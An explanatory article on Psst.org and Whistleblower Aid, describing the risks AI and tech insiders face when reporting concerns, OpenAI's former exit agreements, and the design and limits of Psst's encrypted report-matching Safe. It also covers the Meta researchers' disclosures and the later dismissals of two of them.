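# Psst.org and Whistleblower Aid: Legal and Technical Support for AI Whistleblowers

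## Why AI insiders need outside help to speak

Psst.org and Whistleblower Aid are nonprofit organisations that give free legal help to people who have seen something at work that they think the public or the authorities should know about. Both take clients from technology companies, including those that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whistleblower Aid opened in 2017 and represents clients before regulators, the US Congress and the press. Psst opened in 2024 and also runs the Safe, an encrypted online system where workers can deposit reports.

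Psst.org and Whistleblower Aid serve insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors with non-public knowledge of a company. An insider becomes a whistleblower by reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator, a legislator or sometimes a journalist. In AI, that step can be very expensive, and the law has offered little protection for reporting much of what worries insiders.

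### What an insider stands to lose

The most obvious risk is dismissal. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was fired over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. The public evidence does not show which account is right. That uncertainty deters colleagues who are considering whether to speak, because an employer may decide afterwards that a conversation it seemed to have authorised broke the rules.

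Insiders who leave also risk losing money. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work. Anyone who quits early loses the part that has not vested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over fears about AI safety. He had been there four months, and his equity would have started to vest at six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up pay he had not yet earned. Vested equity should be safe when an employee leaves, but until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff had reason to think they could lose theirs.

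The third danger is a lawsuit. Technology workers routinely sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid sharing a company's confidential information, and an employer can sue over a breach. Some also sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the company even using public facts. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won $27 million for Google employees in a dispute over confidentiality terms, told The Washington Post (2024) that employers are willing to risk going to court because leaks sometimes cost them far more than litigation does.

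Anonymity protects insiders only while the employer cannot work out who spoke, and a detailed report narrows the suspects to the few people who knew the details. Jennifer Gibson, one of Psst's founders, argued in Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025) that when employers identify and punish sources, other people stop coming forward.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting the course of AI, and resigned in April 2024. When he left, he declined to sign an agreement that included a promise never to disparage the company. He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, though he did not yet know what he would want to say. In May he estimated on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the equity he was giving up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Gazetteer SF put its value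 at about $1.7 million.

On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of OpenAI's exit papers. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, sets out the terms. Signers could never criticise OpenAI or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. The secrecy clause explains why so few outsiders knew about the agreement. People who had signed it could not describe it, so it became public only through someone who had refused to sign.

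Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter, later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox responded by publishing leaked company documents. Business Insider reported that one of them, from April 2023, had Altman's signature. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) also reports an apology from the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and a promise to drop the non-disparagement clause from future exit papers. The company also released former employees from their existing non-disparagement obligations, unless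 those were mutual.

Under the terms of that message, Kokotajlo kept his equity, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still restricted what he could say. He said on a podcast in June that it made details of what was going wrong at OpenAI "tricky" to discuss. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who was by then representing 15 former OpenAI employees for free, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to extract a non-disparagement promise. His clients still worried about liability, and a good legal argument does not prevent a very rich company from suing.

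In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that his company's standard severance agreements had included terms similar to OpenAI's. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones. Both companies backed away from these terms voluntarily. As AIWI points out, quoting the legal publication Lawfare, the law that let OpenAI propose such contracts did not change, and another AI company could propose them again.

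### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of these, all former employees, signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, including all four current employees, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind employee, and Neel Nanda, a current one. Nanda was the only signatory to criticise the industry under his own name while working at either company. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

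The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. The company will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
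3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees take risk-related concerns about its technology to the public as well as to those bodies, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who make risk-related confidential information public after other processes have failed.

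The demand about confidential information goes furthest, but the signatories qualified it. They accepted that people should not release secrets unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it before going public. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to go directly to the public.

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had a hotline where staff could raise concerns anonymously. A company hotline provides only part of what the signatories wanted, which included a way to take concerns to regulators and an independent body. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

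Some readers found the accusations behind the letter thin. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* picks out Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in press coverage at the time, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The article suggests that the signatories' contracts may have kept them from saying more. That may be so, but it is an awkward defence, because outsiders can't tell whether someone bound by a confidentiality agreement has a great deal to tell or very little.

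The letter's central complaint was that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Whistleblower law bars employers from retaliating against people who make certain reports, known as protected disclosures. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and subtler forms of punishment. To be protected, a disclosure usually has to concern a breach of a law or regulation. An accountant who reports falsified books to the authorities easily meets that test, but an AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may not, because in 2024 few rules in the United States governed how companies tested or released such models.

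That same summer, the Post reported that OpenAI employees believed the company had rushed the safety tests of a new model to meet a May launch date, and had "failed" to live up to its own testing protocol. Held said that OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful. Even if the employees were right, someone who took the story to a regulator or a newspaper could not count on protection, because the protocol was company policy and a company that breaks its own policy does not necessarily commit a crime. Legislators have since passed or proposed laws aimed at this gap.

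### The complaint to the SEC

One group of OpenAI whistleblowers did find a law to invoke. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets, set up a whistleblower programme after the 2008 financial crisis. Insiders can report possible violations of securities law, typically that a company misled investors, and if a report leads to a large enough penalty, the SEC pays the insider a share. Insiders can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. An SEC rule also forbids companies, whether privately held or publicly traded, from obstructing such reports, including through confidentiality agreements.

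The whistleblowers filed their complaint in June 2024 and sent a letter on 1 July to SEC chairman Gary Gensler, which the Post made public on 13 July. Their lawyer was Stephen Kohn of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, who belongs to neither Psst nor Whistleblower Aid. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The agreements also required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, to keep the agreements confidential even though they contained securities violations, and to waive the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

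The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, even if the company had since corrected the problem, and to require it to tell all past and current staff that they were free to report. The SEC had already sanctioned the engineering contractor KBR over such terms in 2015, and in January 2024 J.P. Morgan's securities arm agreed to pay $18 million over a similar violation. OpenAI's spokeswoman Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

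Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. AIWI has found no public record of any action. The complaint also prompted Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, to write to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked, among other things, how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it.

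The complaint fits the open letter's argument. The whistleblowers were worried about dangerous AI, but the problem they could take to a regulator was a set of defective contracts. Finding that kind of legal basis takes a specialist lawyer. An insider who consults one also gains attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of most legal proceedings. Talking to a colleague doesn't give the insider this protection, and neither does talking to the company's lawyers, because their client is the company and any privilege belongs to it. AIWI reviewed OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns and criticised it for not assuring employees that the company wouldn't use privilege to keep its internal investigations out of a later court case.

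### Two places to turn

Whistleblower Aid was founded in response to the cost of independent legal advice. John Tye, a lawyer at the State Department, learned in a classified briefing about a little-known presidential order that gave US intelligence agencies broad surveillance powers. He raised the alarm through legal channels, without leaking classified information, and paid $13,000 for his own representation. "But I was lucky," he told Washingtonian (2017), since he had legal training and the money. Tye and the attorney who had represented him, Mark Zaid, launched Whistleblower Aid on 18 September 2017 for people with neither. They intended it for federal employees, contractors and members of the military, according to Federal News Network's *New whistleblower non-profit looks to raise protections, lower barriers to legal resources*. About half of Whistleblower Aid's cases now come from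 technology, according to a directory that AIWI keeps.

The organisation is legally Values United, a Louisiana nonprofit that dates from 2009 and lay dormant until Tye's project revived it. Its finances look stretched. Tax-filing figures on Siviq, a site with data on nonprofits, show revenue of $1.36 million and expenses of $2.14 million in 2024. At the end of that year, its debts exceeded its assets by about $517,000.

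Before founding Psst, Gibson, a lawyer, ran the whistleblower protection programme at the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports people who take information to the press. During the war in Gaza, she saw that three insiders at Meta, the owner of Facebook, each had one piece of a story about how the company moderated posts. Each was working with a different journalist or campaign group, and the story never came out. She founded Psst in September 2024 with Rebecca Petras, a former journalist who had headed operations at the Signals Network, and Amber Scorah, who had co-founded Lioness, an organisation that helped whistleblowers tell their stories. They thought insiders with partial knowledge would take less risk and achieve more if they came forward together. Gibson became executive director in February 2026, as Psst (2026) announced.

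Psst's early appeal for funds lists a $400,000 grant from the Silicon Valley Community Fund and $16,000 from individuals, whom the founders declined to name to Columbia Journalism Review. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported that Psst had five employees in 2025 and a network of outside lawyers who work for free, or for a share of the award if a client sues and wins.

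## How Psst's Safe stores and matches reports

Psst's founders wanted insiders with partial knowledge to come forward together, but people who keep quiet can't easily find each other. Colleagues who share a concern may each wait for someone else to speak, because whoever speaks first takes most of the risk. Jennifer Gibson calls this the "first mover problem". Mark MacGann, who gave journalists more than 100,000 Uber records and now sits on Psst's board, waited many months for other worried colleagues to step forward, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. The Safe lets an employee leave a report that stays sealed until a colleague leaves a similar one.

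### An idea from sexual assault reporting

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes the general scheme, in which someone gives sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions fixed in advance. For example, a victim of harassment could lodge a complaint that reaches the authorities only if at least one more person accuses the same individual. The paper lists corporate whistleblowing among other possible uses.

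Callisto, a US nonprofit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault, and Gibson told GIJN that Psst loosely modelled the Safe on it. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a survey of more than 200 college survivors, most of whom thought reporting an assault was not worth it unless they knew they were not the only victim. Matching reports suits college assaults because repeat offenders commit an estimated 90 per cent of them, so there is often a second victim. Similarly, a harmful company practice tends to have several witnesses.

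### Making a deposit

Psst opened the Safe to technology and government workers on 20 January 2025. Before accepting a report, Psst asks whether the visitor is using a work computer, phone or network. Anyone using one should leave the site, clear the browser's cache and return on a personal device with no employer software. Encryption can't protect what someone types on a device their employer is monitoring.

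The depositor writes a description of the concern and chooses what should happen to it:

1. Psst's lawyers read it immediately and give advice.
2. It stays encrypted unless it matches another deposit, and then a lawyer gets in touch.
3. It stays private, as a dated record that the depositor can use later.

About a year after Psst's founding, GIJN reported that the third option did not yet work. By August 2026 Psst was listing it alongside the others.

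Depositors can stay anonymous, but anyone who wants a reply has to leave a means of contact. Psst recommends the encrypted messaging app Signal or an encrypted email service such as Proton Mail. According to AIWI's contact guide *Psst.org*, the first message should contain no attachments or classified information. Psst aims to answer requests for advice within three business days, and people with urgent cases can message its lawyers directly on Signal.

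Depositors who choose either of the first two options also confirm that they are seeking legal advice. Psst relies on that confirmation to bring the deposit under attorney-client privilege. The case for privilege looks weaker when someone saves a record without asking for advice.

Depositors can tag their reports with the organisation, the department and the type of concern, and Psst's lawyers compare these tags by hand. When two reports seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each depositor separately to discuss legal options. Neither depositor learns who the other is or what the other wrote.

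Psst gives differing accounts of when depositors consent to decryption. On the Safe's login page, it tells them that by proceeding they consent to this process, including the decryption, but on its home page it says that after a match they "can choose to have it de-encrypted" and sent to the lawyers. It is safer for depositors to assume that a lawyer will read a matched report before asking them anything. After that they keep control, since both have to agree before Psst puts them in touch, as TIME reported at the launch. TIME described the Safe as a one-way system, so the conversation with the lawyer moves to an app such as Signal.

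### Who holds the key

Psst built the Safe on Hush Line, open-source software that journalists and lawyers use to receive confidential tips. The sender's browser encrypts the message with the recipient's public key, which anyone may have, and only the matching private key can decrypt it. Hush Line's *Set Up Message Encryption* states that only the recipient has that private key. The Open Technology Fund (2024) reviewed an early version of the software and found that, once a recipient had set up a public key, the server stored no readable messages and had no need to store the private key. Anyone who copied the messages from such a server would get encrypted text. The review covered Hush Line in general, so it is only indirect evidence about Psst's installation.

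Psst's lawyers hold the Safe's private key. They could open a waiting deposit at any time, and only their promise and professional duties prevent this. They also need to see the tags before any match, so they may know from the first deposit that someone in a particular department of a company is worried about, say, fraud.

Callisto's designers went further, reasoning that if any employee could decrypt the reports, a court could order Callisto to make that employee do it. They therefore gave the keys only to outside lawyers and designed the encryption so that even those lawyers could not open an unmatched report.

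Each Callisto user names the offender by an unambiguous identifier, such as a phone number or the address of a social media profile. The user's browser and a separate server together turn this identifier into a long, random-looking number, without revealing to the server whom the user has named. The browser then uses that number to derive the slope *a* and the intercept *k* of a straight line, *y* = *ax* + *k*. Users who enter the same identifier get the same line. The intercept *k* is the key that opens the report, but each report contains only one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single report reveals nothing about *k*. Two points determine the line, so once a second user files a report with the same identifier, the lawyer can calculate *k* and open both reports. A user who files twice with the same identifier produces the same point both times, so the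 lawyer still can't calculate *k*.

Psst would have trouble copying this exactly, because a workplace concern has no unique identifier like a phone number. Two engineers worried about the same rushed safety test might tag it differently, one as "AI safety" and the other as "fraud". A lawyer comparing the tags by hand may suspect a connection that a program looking for identical tags would miss. Gibson told TIME she had sketched a version in which a closed, secure language model would do the matching, "so that even I don't see it unless there's a match".

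### The Harvard prototypes

In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on tools for a more automatic Safe. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer at the lab, describes two problems they worked on: how someone can prove they work for a company without revealing who they are, and how to match reports without trusting a person to compare them.

The engineers built three ways of proving employment:

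- **Network address.** Large companies own known blocks of internet addresses. An employee connects to Psst's server from the office network, with the connection disguised as a visit to an ordinary website. The server recognises the company's address and issues a signed token confirming that an anonymous user was recently on that network.
- **A verified profile.** Sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub already check work email addresses. A browser extension produces cryptographic proof that the site has verified an address at the company, while hiding the person's name and full address. Former employees can use this too, if they verified the address before leaving.
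- **A signed email.** The tool generates a random grocery list, which the employee sends from a work account to a personal one. Company mail servers add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, so the signed list shows that its sender has a work address there.

Each method excludes some people. Small companies often have no address block of their own, and visitors may use a large company's network. Two of the methods require employees to use their employer's systems, which the current Safe tells depositors to avoid. The disguise may work, but the code is public, so an employer that learned of the grocery lists could search its outgoing mail for them.

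The lab designed the Rendezvous Protocol to match reports. The employee's device encrypts the report so that only the recipient, such as Psst, can read it. It then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to separate servers, which different organisations would run. The servers hold the fragments until enough matching reports arrive. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* defines matching reports as those about the same company and the same type of issue.

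Suppose that an accountant at Company Y files a report tagged "Company Y, fraud", and three months later an engineer there files another. The system has five servers, any three of which hold enough fragments to reassemble a report, and Psst has set the threshold for a match at two reports. The accountant and the engineer can each read only their own report throughout. The others can read the following:

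| Stage | Each server | Psst's lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant files | The category "Company Y, fraud" and one unreadable fragment | Nothing |
| The engineer files | The same category again and a second unreadable fragment | Nothing |
| One or two servers send their fragments | No more than before | Nothing, because they need fragments from three servers |
| A third server sends its fragments | No more than before | Both reports, after reassembling them and decrypting them with the private key |

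The reports would still get through if two servers failed or refused to cooperate. Hackers who broke into three servers before the engineer filed could reassemble the accountant's encrypted report, but they would need Psst's private key to read it. Psst has that key, so it could read the report early if three server operators were willing to help. The protection against Psst therefore depends on who runs the servers.

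The lab also explored trusted execution environments, sealed areas within a processor that even the computer's owner cannot inspect. The matching program would run inside one, and a depositor's device could check that it was the right program before sending anything. Depositors would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Trapp acknowledges that some manufacturers have a history of security flaws. She suggests combining chips from several manufacturers with the Rendezvous Protocol so that no single flaw would expose the reports.

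All of this was still at the prototype stage in late 2026. In August 2025 Semafor reported that staff were matching deposits by hand while Psst developed an algorithm. In mid-2026 Psst was still advertising in its *About US* for a software engineer, on a contract of about three months, to build a version with trusted hardware and better checks on depositors. Psst's *Safe*, its public guide to the system, still listed encrypted pattern recognition as a feature of "upcoming versions" in December 2026. Insiders can currently use an encrypted form and a set of tags, which lawyers compare.

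### Why matches are rare

Even a perfect matching system needs two people to use it. Suppose that *n* colleagues share a concern and each deposits a report with probability *p*. The chance that nobody does so is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance that exactly one person does is *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of at least two deposits:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

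| Colleagues who share the concern | Each deposits with probability 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% | 62% |
| 30 | 45% | 82% | 99% |

These illustrative figures use invented probabilities and assume that colleagues decide independently and that their tags match. In reality, a public scandal might prompt several people to deposit reports in the same week, and news of a firing might deter all of them.

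Someone who has already made a deposit has better odds of a match, because only one more person has to act. If each colleague deposits with probability 10 per cent, that person has a 61 per cent chance of a match when ten people share the concern, and 19 per cent when three do. Psst would also gain from being better known, since the table shows that with ten colleagues, raising each person's probability from 10 to 20 per cent more than doubles the chance of a match.

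Gibson told GIJN that Psst had received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in a test version of the Safe. One of the depositors was a former head of security at WhatsApp. Gibson said the system had found at least one match, which she could not describe. With only 55 deposits spread across the technology industry and government, few are likely to concern the same problem at the same employer.

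Most people also wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, so the Safe has worked mainly as a secure way to reach one. That is useful, but there is very little evidence yet on whether people who would otherwise have stayed silent speak up because of matching. Gibson hoped for a couple of hundred requests and more use of matching by the end of the second year. That year ended in September 2026, and Psst does not appear to have published a newer count.

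### Weaknesses and Psst's replies

TIME pointed out that a company could sue Psst for the key to see the deposits. Privilege should defeat such a lawsuit, but it offers no protection against an opponent who ignores the law. Gibson accepts these limits and argues that the status quo is riskier. Her argument is convincing for someone who would otherwise confide in a colleague or write to a journalist without advice, but less so for someone who would otherwise have said nothing, since they would have left no record to seize.

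The Safe also runs in a web browser, which makes it slightly easier to attack than an app such as Signal. A website sends its code to the browser when someone visits, so an attacker who controlled the server could change that code to copy a report before the browser encrypted it. Micah Lee, an engineer who worked on Hush Line, told TIME that the tool involves "some security and usability tradeoffs" but fills an important need. Sources can use it without installing anything, and moving later conversations to Signal limits what passes through the browser.

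Someone could also file a false report to invent a scandal, or a company could plant one to find out whether anyone else had filed a report. Trapp responds that Psst's fieldwork found a relatively low risk of outsiders posing as insiders at large organisations, and that lawyers or journalists would weed out spurious reports later. Proof of employment would not stop a loyal employee from filing a decoy at a manager's request. The decoy might cause a lawyer to open a genuine report, but it would not reveal that report to the company. The main danger is that the lawyer might believe the decoy and introduce the two depositors.

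Matching helps least in small teams. Gibson argues that a group protects its members because the company can't immediately tell who supplied the information, and she cites Psst's work with former Microsoft employees. Her argument holds when dozens of people could have been the source, but not when only three people knew about a decision and two of them report it. Psst lets depositors stay anonymous and gives them legal advice before they decide whether to go further, but a lawyer may have to tell them that any published version of the story would expose them.

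## How the lawyers take a disclosure forward, and what came of their cases

An insider who reaches a lawyer, through the Safe or otherwise, still has to decide what to report, who should receive it and whether to give their name. Whistleblower Aid has publicly guided more clients through these decisions than Psst has, so its method is easier to trace.

### From first message to client

Whistleblower Aid tells people not to contact it from a computer that belongs to their employer or the government. It advises them to use a personal laptop on a Wi-Fi network with no link to them or their employer, such as one at a coffee shop in another neighbourhood. There they install the Tor Browser, which sends traffic through several relays to hide its origin. Including a Signal number in the message can speed up the reply, but the lawyers won't call someone who leaves a number without describing the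 problem.

Whistleblower Aid advised people in Britain and Ireland to use Signal for less sensitive cases and SecureDrop for the most sensitive. SecureDrop is open-source software that many newsrooms use to receive documents from anonymous sources. Federal News Network reported at the launch that Whistleblower Aid had altered its copy to filter out classified documents.

According to an older version of the organisation's website, the lawyers reviewed every message but chose their cases at their own discretion, and generally told people of a rejection within two weeks. People could send a first message anonymously, but Whistleblower Aid said the lawyers could not give legal advice to anyone whose identity they had not verified. Attorney-client privilege covered these early conversations even if the lawyers turned the case down.

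Once the lawyers accept a client, they have to separate what the client saw from what the client heard or suspects, and work out which laws the company may have broken. For six Meta researchers in 2025, they assembled internal documents and a sworn declaration from each. Lying in a sworn declaration can be a crime, so an investigator has more reason to take one seriously than an unsigned tip.

### Choosing who receives the disclosure

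The lawyers can send the same evidence to several bodies with different powers. The SEC can act if a company misled its investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers, enforces the federal law on children's online privacy and can penalise a company that breaks an FTC order. Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and change the law, but it can't fine a company or give someone their job back. The Meta researchers' disclosure went to all three. The researchers alleged that Meta's leaders had lied to shareholders, the public and Congress, so each recipient had a reason to look into it.

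John Tye, Whistleblower Aid's co-founder, said at the launch that "whistleblowing is not the same as leaking". He defined whistleblowing as exposing lawbreaking by government, and leaking as giving classified information to someone not authorised to receive it. A person could do either or both. These definitions suited the government workers Whistleblower Aid first set out to help. They fit technology companies less well, because a company's secrets are usually confidential rather than classified, and an employee who reveals them is more likely to be sued than prosecuted. Companies also use the word "leaker" much more loosely than Tye did, sometimes for people who took their evidence to Congress.

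Talking to the press is legally riskier than talking to a regulator. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain violations to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the law did not protect two Boeing employees who had gone to a newspaper. A lawyer therefore has good reason to send a disclosure to the authorities first. The Meta researchers' disclosure reached Congress on 14 May 2025, and The Washington Post published its story almost four months later, the day before a Senate hearing.

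If the employer retaliates, Whistleblower Aid works with employment law specialists. When Meta dismissed two of the researchers, the Washington firm Katz Banks Kumin represented them over the loss of their jobs, while Whistleblower Aid continued to represent them in their dealings with Congress.

### Scope and cost

AIWI's directory contradicts itself on whether Whistleblower Aid takes cases in which nobody has broken the law. *Our Services*, on Whistleblower Aid's older site, offered to consider issues from "any area of U.S. law or policy", which could include a danger that no law yet covers. Elsewhere on that site, the organisation invited people to get in touch if they knew of "unlawful activity". An AI researcher worried about a legal but dangerous product could reasonably ask for help, but the lawyers might not take the case. They would probably look for a legal basis, such as a false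 statement to investors.

Whistleblower Aid described its work for clients as free "unless we recover a monetary award". That condition matters most for reports to the SEC, where awards can reach 30 per cent of the money the agency collects. Psst's outside lawyers work on similar terms, so a client of either organisation should ask at the start what share of any award the lawyers would take.

Psst differs more in how little it asks of people at the start. GIJN quotes it as offering help "without having to go full 'whistleblower'". Someone can deposit a small piece of information, get advice and go no further.

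| | Whistleblower Aid | Psst |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Tor and SecureDrop, or Signal | The Safe, or Signal |
| Anonymity towards the lawyers | Ends before they give legal advice | Depositors can stay anonymous if they leave a way to reply |
| Main clients | Government and private-sector workers | Technology and government workers |
| Cost to the client | Free, unless there is a monetary award | Free, or a share of any award for the outside lawyers |
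| Help against retaliation | With employment lawyers such as Katz Banks Kumin | With litigators such as Schonbrun Seplow Harris Hoffman & Zeldes |

Other groups also provide support. AIWI's *The AI insider’s OpSec & Privacy Toolkit* offers AI workers security advice, tools and hardware. The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* lists legal representation by its own lawyers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has a defence fund to help with legal costs.

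### Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko

The best-known clients of Whistleblower Aid and Psst worked for Meta, Twitter and Microsoft, not for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Because clients can remain confidential, outsiders can't tell how many people from those four companies have asked for help. Meta also builds AI models, but the Meta whistleblowers described below complained about social media, virtual reality and the security of a messaging app.

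Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. She alleged that the company knew its products harmed people, including teenage girls on Instagram, and had misled investors about it. Whistleblower Aid filed complaints for her with the SEC, and she gave documents to Congress and The Wall Street Journal. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, replied that her claims misrepresented the company. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram after the Journal's first stories. Haugen testified before the Senate in October 2021.

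Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker and Twitter's head of security, lost his job in January 2022. That summer Whistleblower Aid helped him tell the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department that Twitter had serious security weaknesses and had misled regulators about them. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and called his account a false narrative. He testified before the Senate in September. Elon Musk cited the allegations while trying to get out of buying Twitter, but completed the purchase in October.

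### Six researchers at Meta

Whistleblower Aid's next group of clients alleged that after Haugen took internal research to Congress, Meta had its lawyers screen, and sometimes veto, research on virtual reality and young people's safety, according to Lauren Feiner, a reporter at The Verge. If they are right, Haugen's successful disclosure led Meta to produce less of the evidence that a later whistleblower would need.

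Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025) sets out the six researchers' case. They alleged that Meta had deleted or doctored research showing that children, some aged ten or younger, encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence in its virtual reality and other products. A teenager said that a sibling under ten regularly received sexual advances from strangers in virtual reality. In a study of unwanted interactions in virtual reality, a young girl reported being asked to "kiss" another user. When a researcher felt uneasy about instructions to avoid gathering such evidence, a manager told them to "swallow that ick". The researchers also said that a project to improve age checks ended abruptly after it reached Meta's top leadership, and that another, Project Salsa, aimed to lower the minimum age for virtual reality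 from 13 to ten.

The documents described both a formal procedure and individual instructions. In a letter to Meta, reproduced by Senator Blackburn's office in *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, senators described a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra advance review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and trafficking. Researchers reported that monitors from the legal department routinely altered or blocked such work. In a 2023 message quoted by the Post, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher to avoid collecting data that showed children using its headsets, "due to regulatory concerns". A company may have legitimate reasons to involve lawyers in sensitive research, such as protecting the children taking part, but that would not explain this advice.

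Meta denied the allegations. Its spokesperson Dani Lever said the examples had been "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and the company pointed to its research on youth safety in virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, one of the six, replied that they had never alleged a blanket ban. In written answers to the Senate, Sattizahn (2025) said that the manipulation and deletion affected safety research, particularly on children under 13. To settle that dispute, investigators would need to compare what researchers found with what the company allowed them to record, because a count of published or approved studies can't settle it.

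Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had led Meta's research on young users of virtual reality, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. A week later ten senators wrote to Meta about the allegations, and Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley later sent a follow-up letter.

Sattizahn also gave evidence in a lawsuit that New Mexico had brought against Meta in 2023, well before the researchers' disclosure. In March 2026 a jury found the company liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and awarded the state $375 million. The verdict covered much more than virtual reality.

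### The dismissal of Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge

Four of the six researchers stayed anonymous at first. Two of them, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, still worked at Meta and appeared as "Charlie" and "Delta" in the public versions of their declarations. By the end of May 2026, Meta had told both that they had lost their jobs.

Their lawyers wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 1 July to describe what had happened, and Grassley (2026) attached their letter to his own letter to Meta. DeFriez had shared the Post's article on Meta's internal platform in September 2025, and the human resources department quickly deleted his post. When he complained, his manager told him that the department had been monitoring him for seven months because of his complaints about internal censorship. The news brought on a flare-up of a chronic illness, and he took medical leave.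 When he returned in January, his manager told him to do no further work. Meta gave him notice on 13 January, citing a reorganisation, although as far as he knew nobody else on his team was laid off. It dismissed Sevedge without his supervisor's knowledge on 20 May, the day he was due to travel for a research project.

The lawyers suggested several ways in which Meta could have identified the two men:

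- Their declarations, which the committee made public, described their roles and the concerns they had raised internally.
- The Post quoted word for word from a message sent to DeFriez personally, and gave Meta the original document when asking for comment.
- Meta learned the titles of documents that the committee had received, and could check its logs to see which employees had opened them.
- At least one of the documents carried a watermark code unique to the employee who had opened it.

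Removing the names gave little protection against these methods. Some of the clues came from ordinary steps in taking a disclosure forward, when the committee published the declarations and the journalists asked Meta to respond. These steps made the allegations more credible and gave the company a fair hearing, but they also gave Meta more information about its critics. Lawyers can reduce the danger by describing a document without supplying a copy, or by leaving out details of a client's role, but this makes the evidence harder to check.

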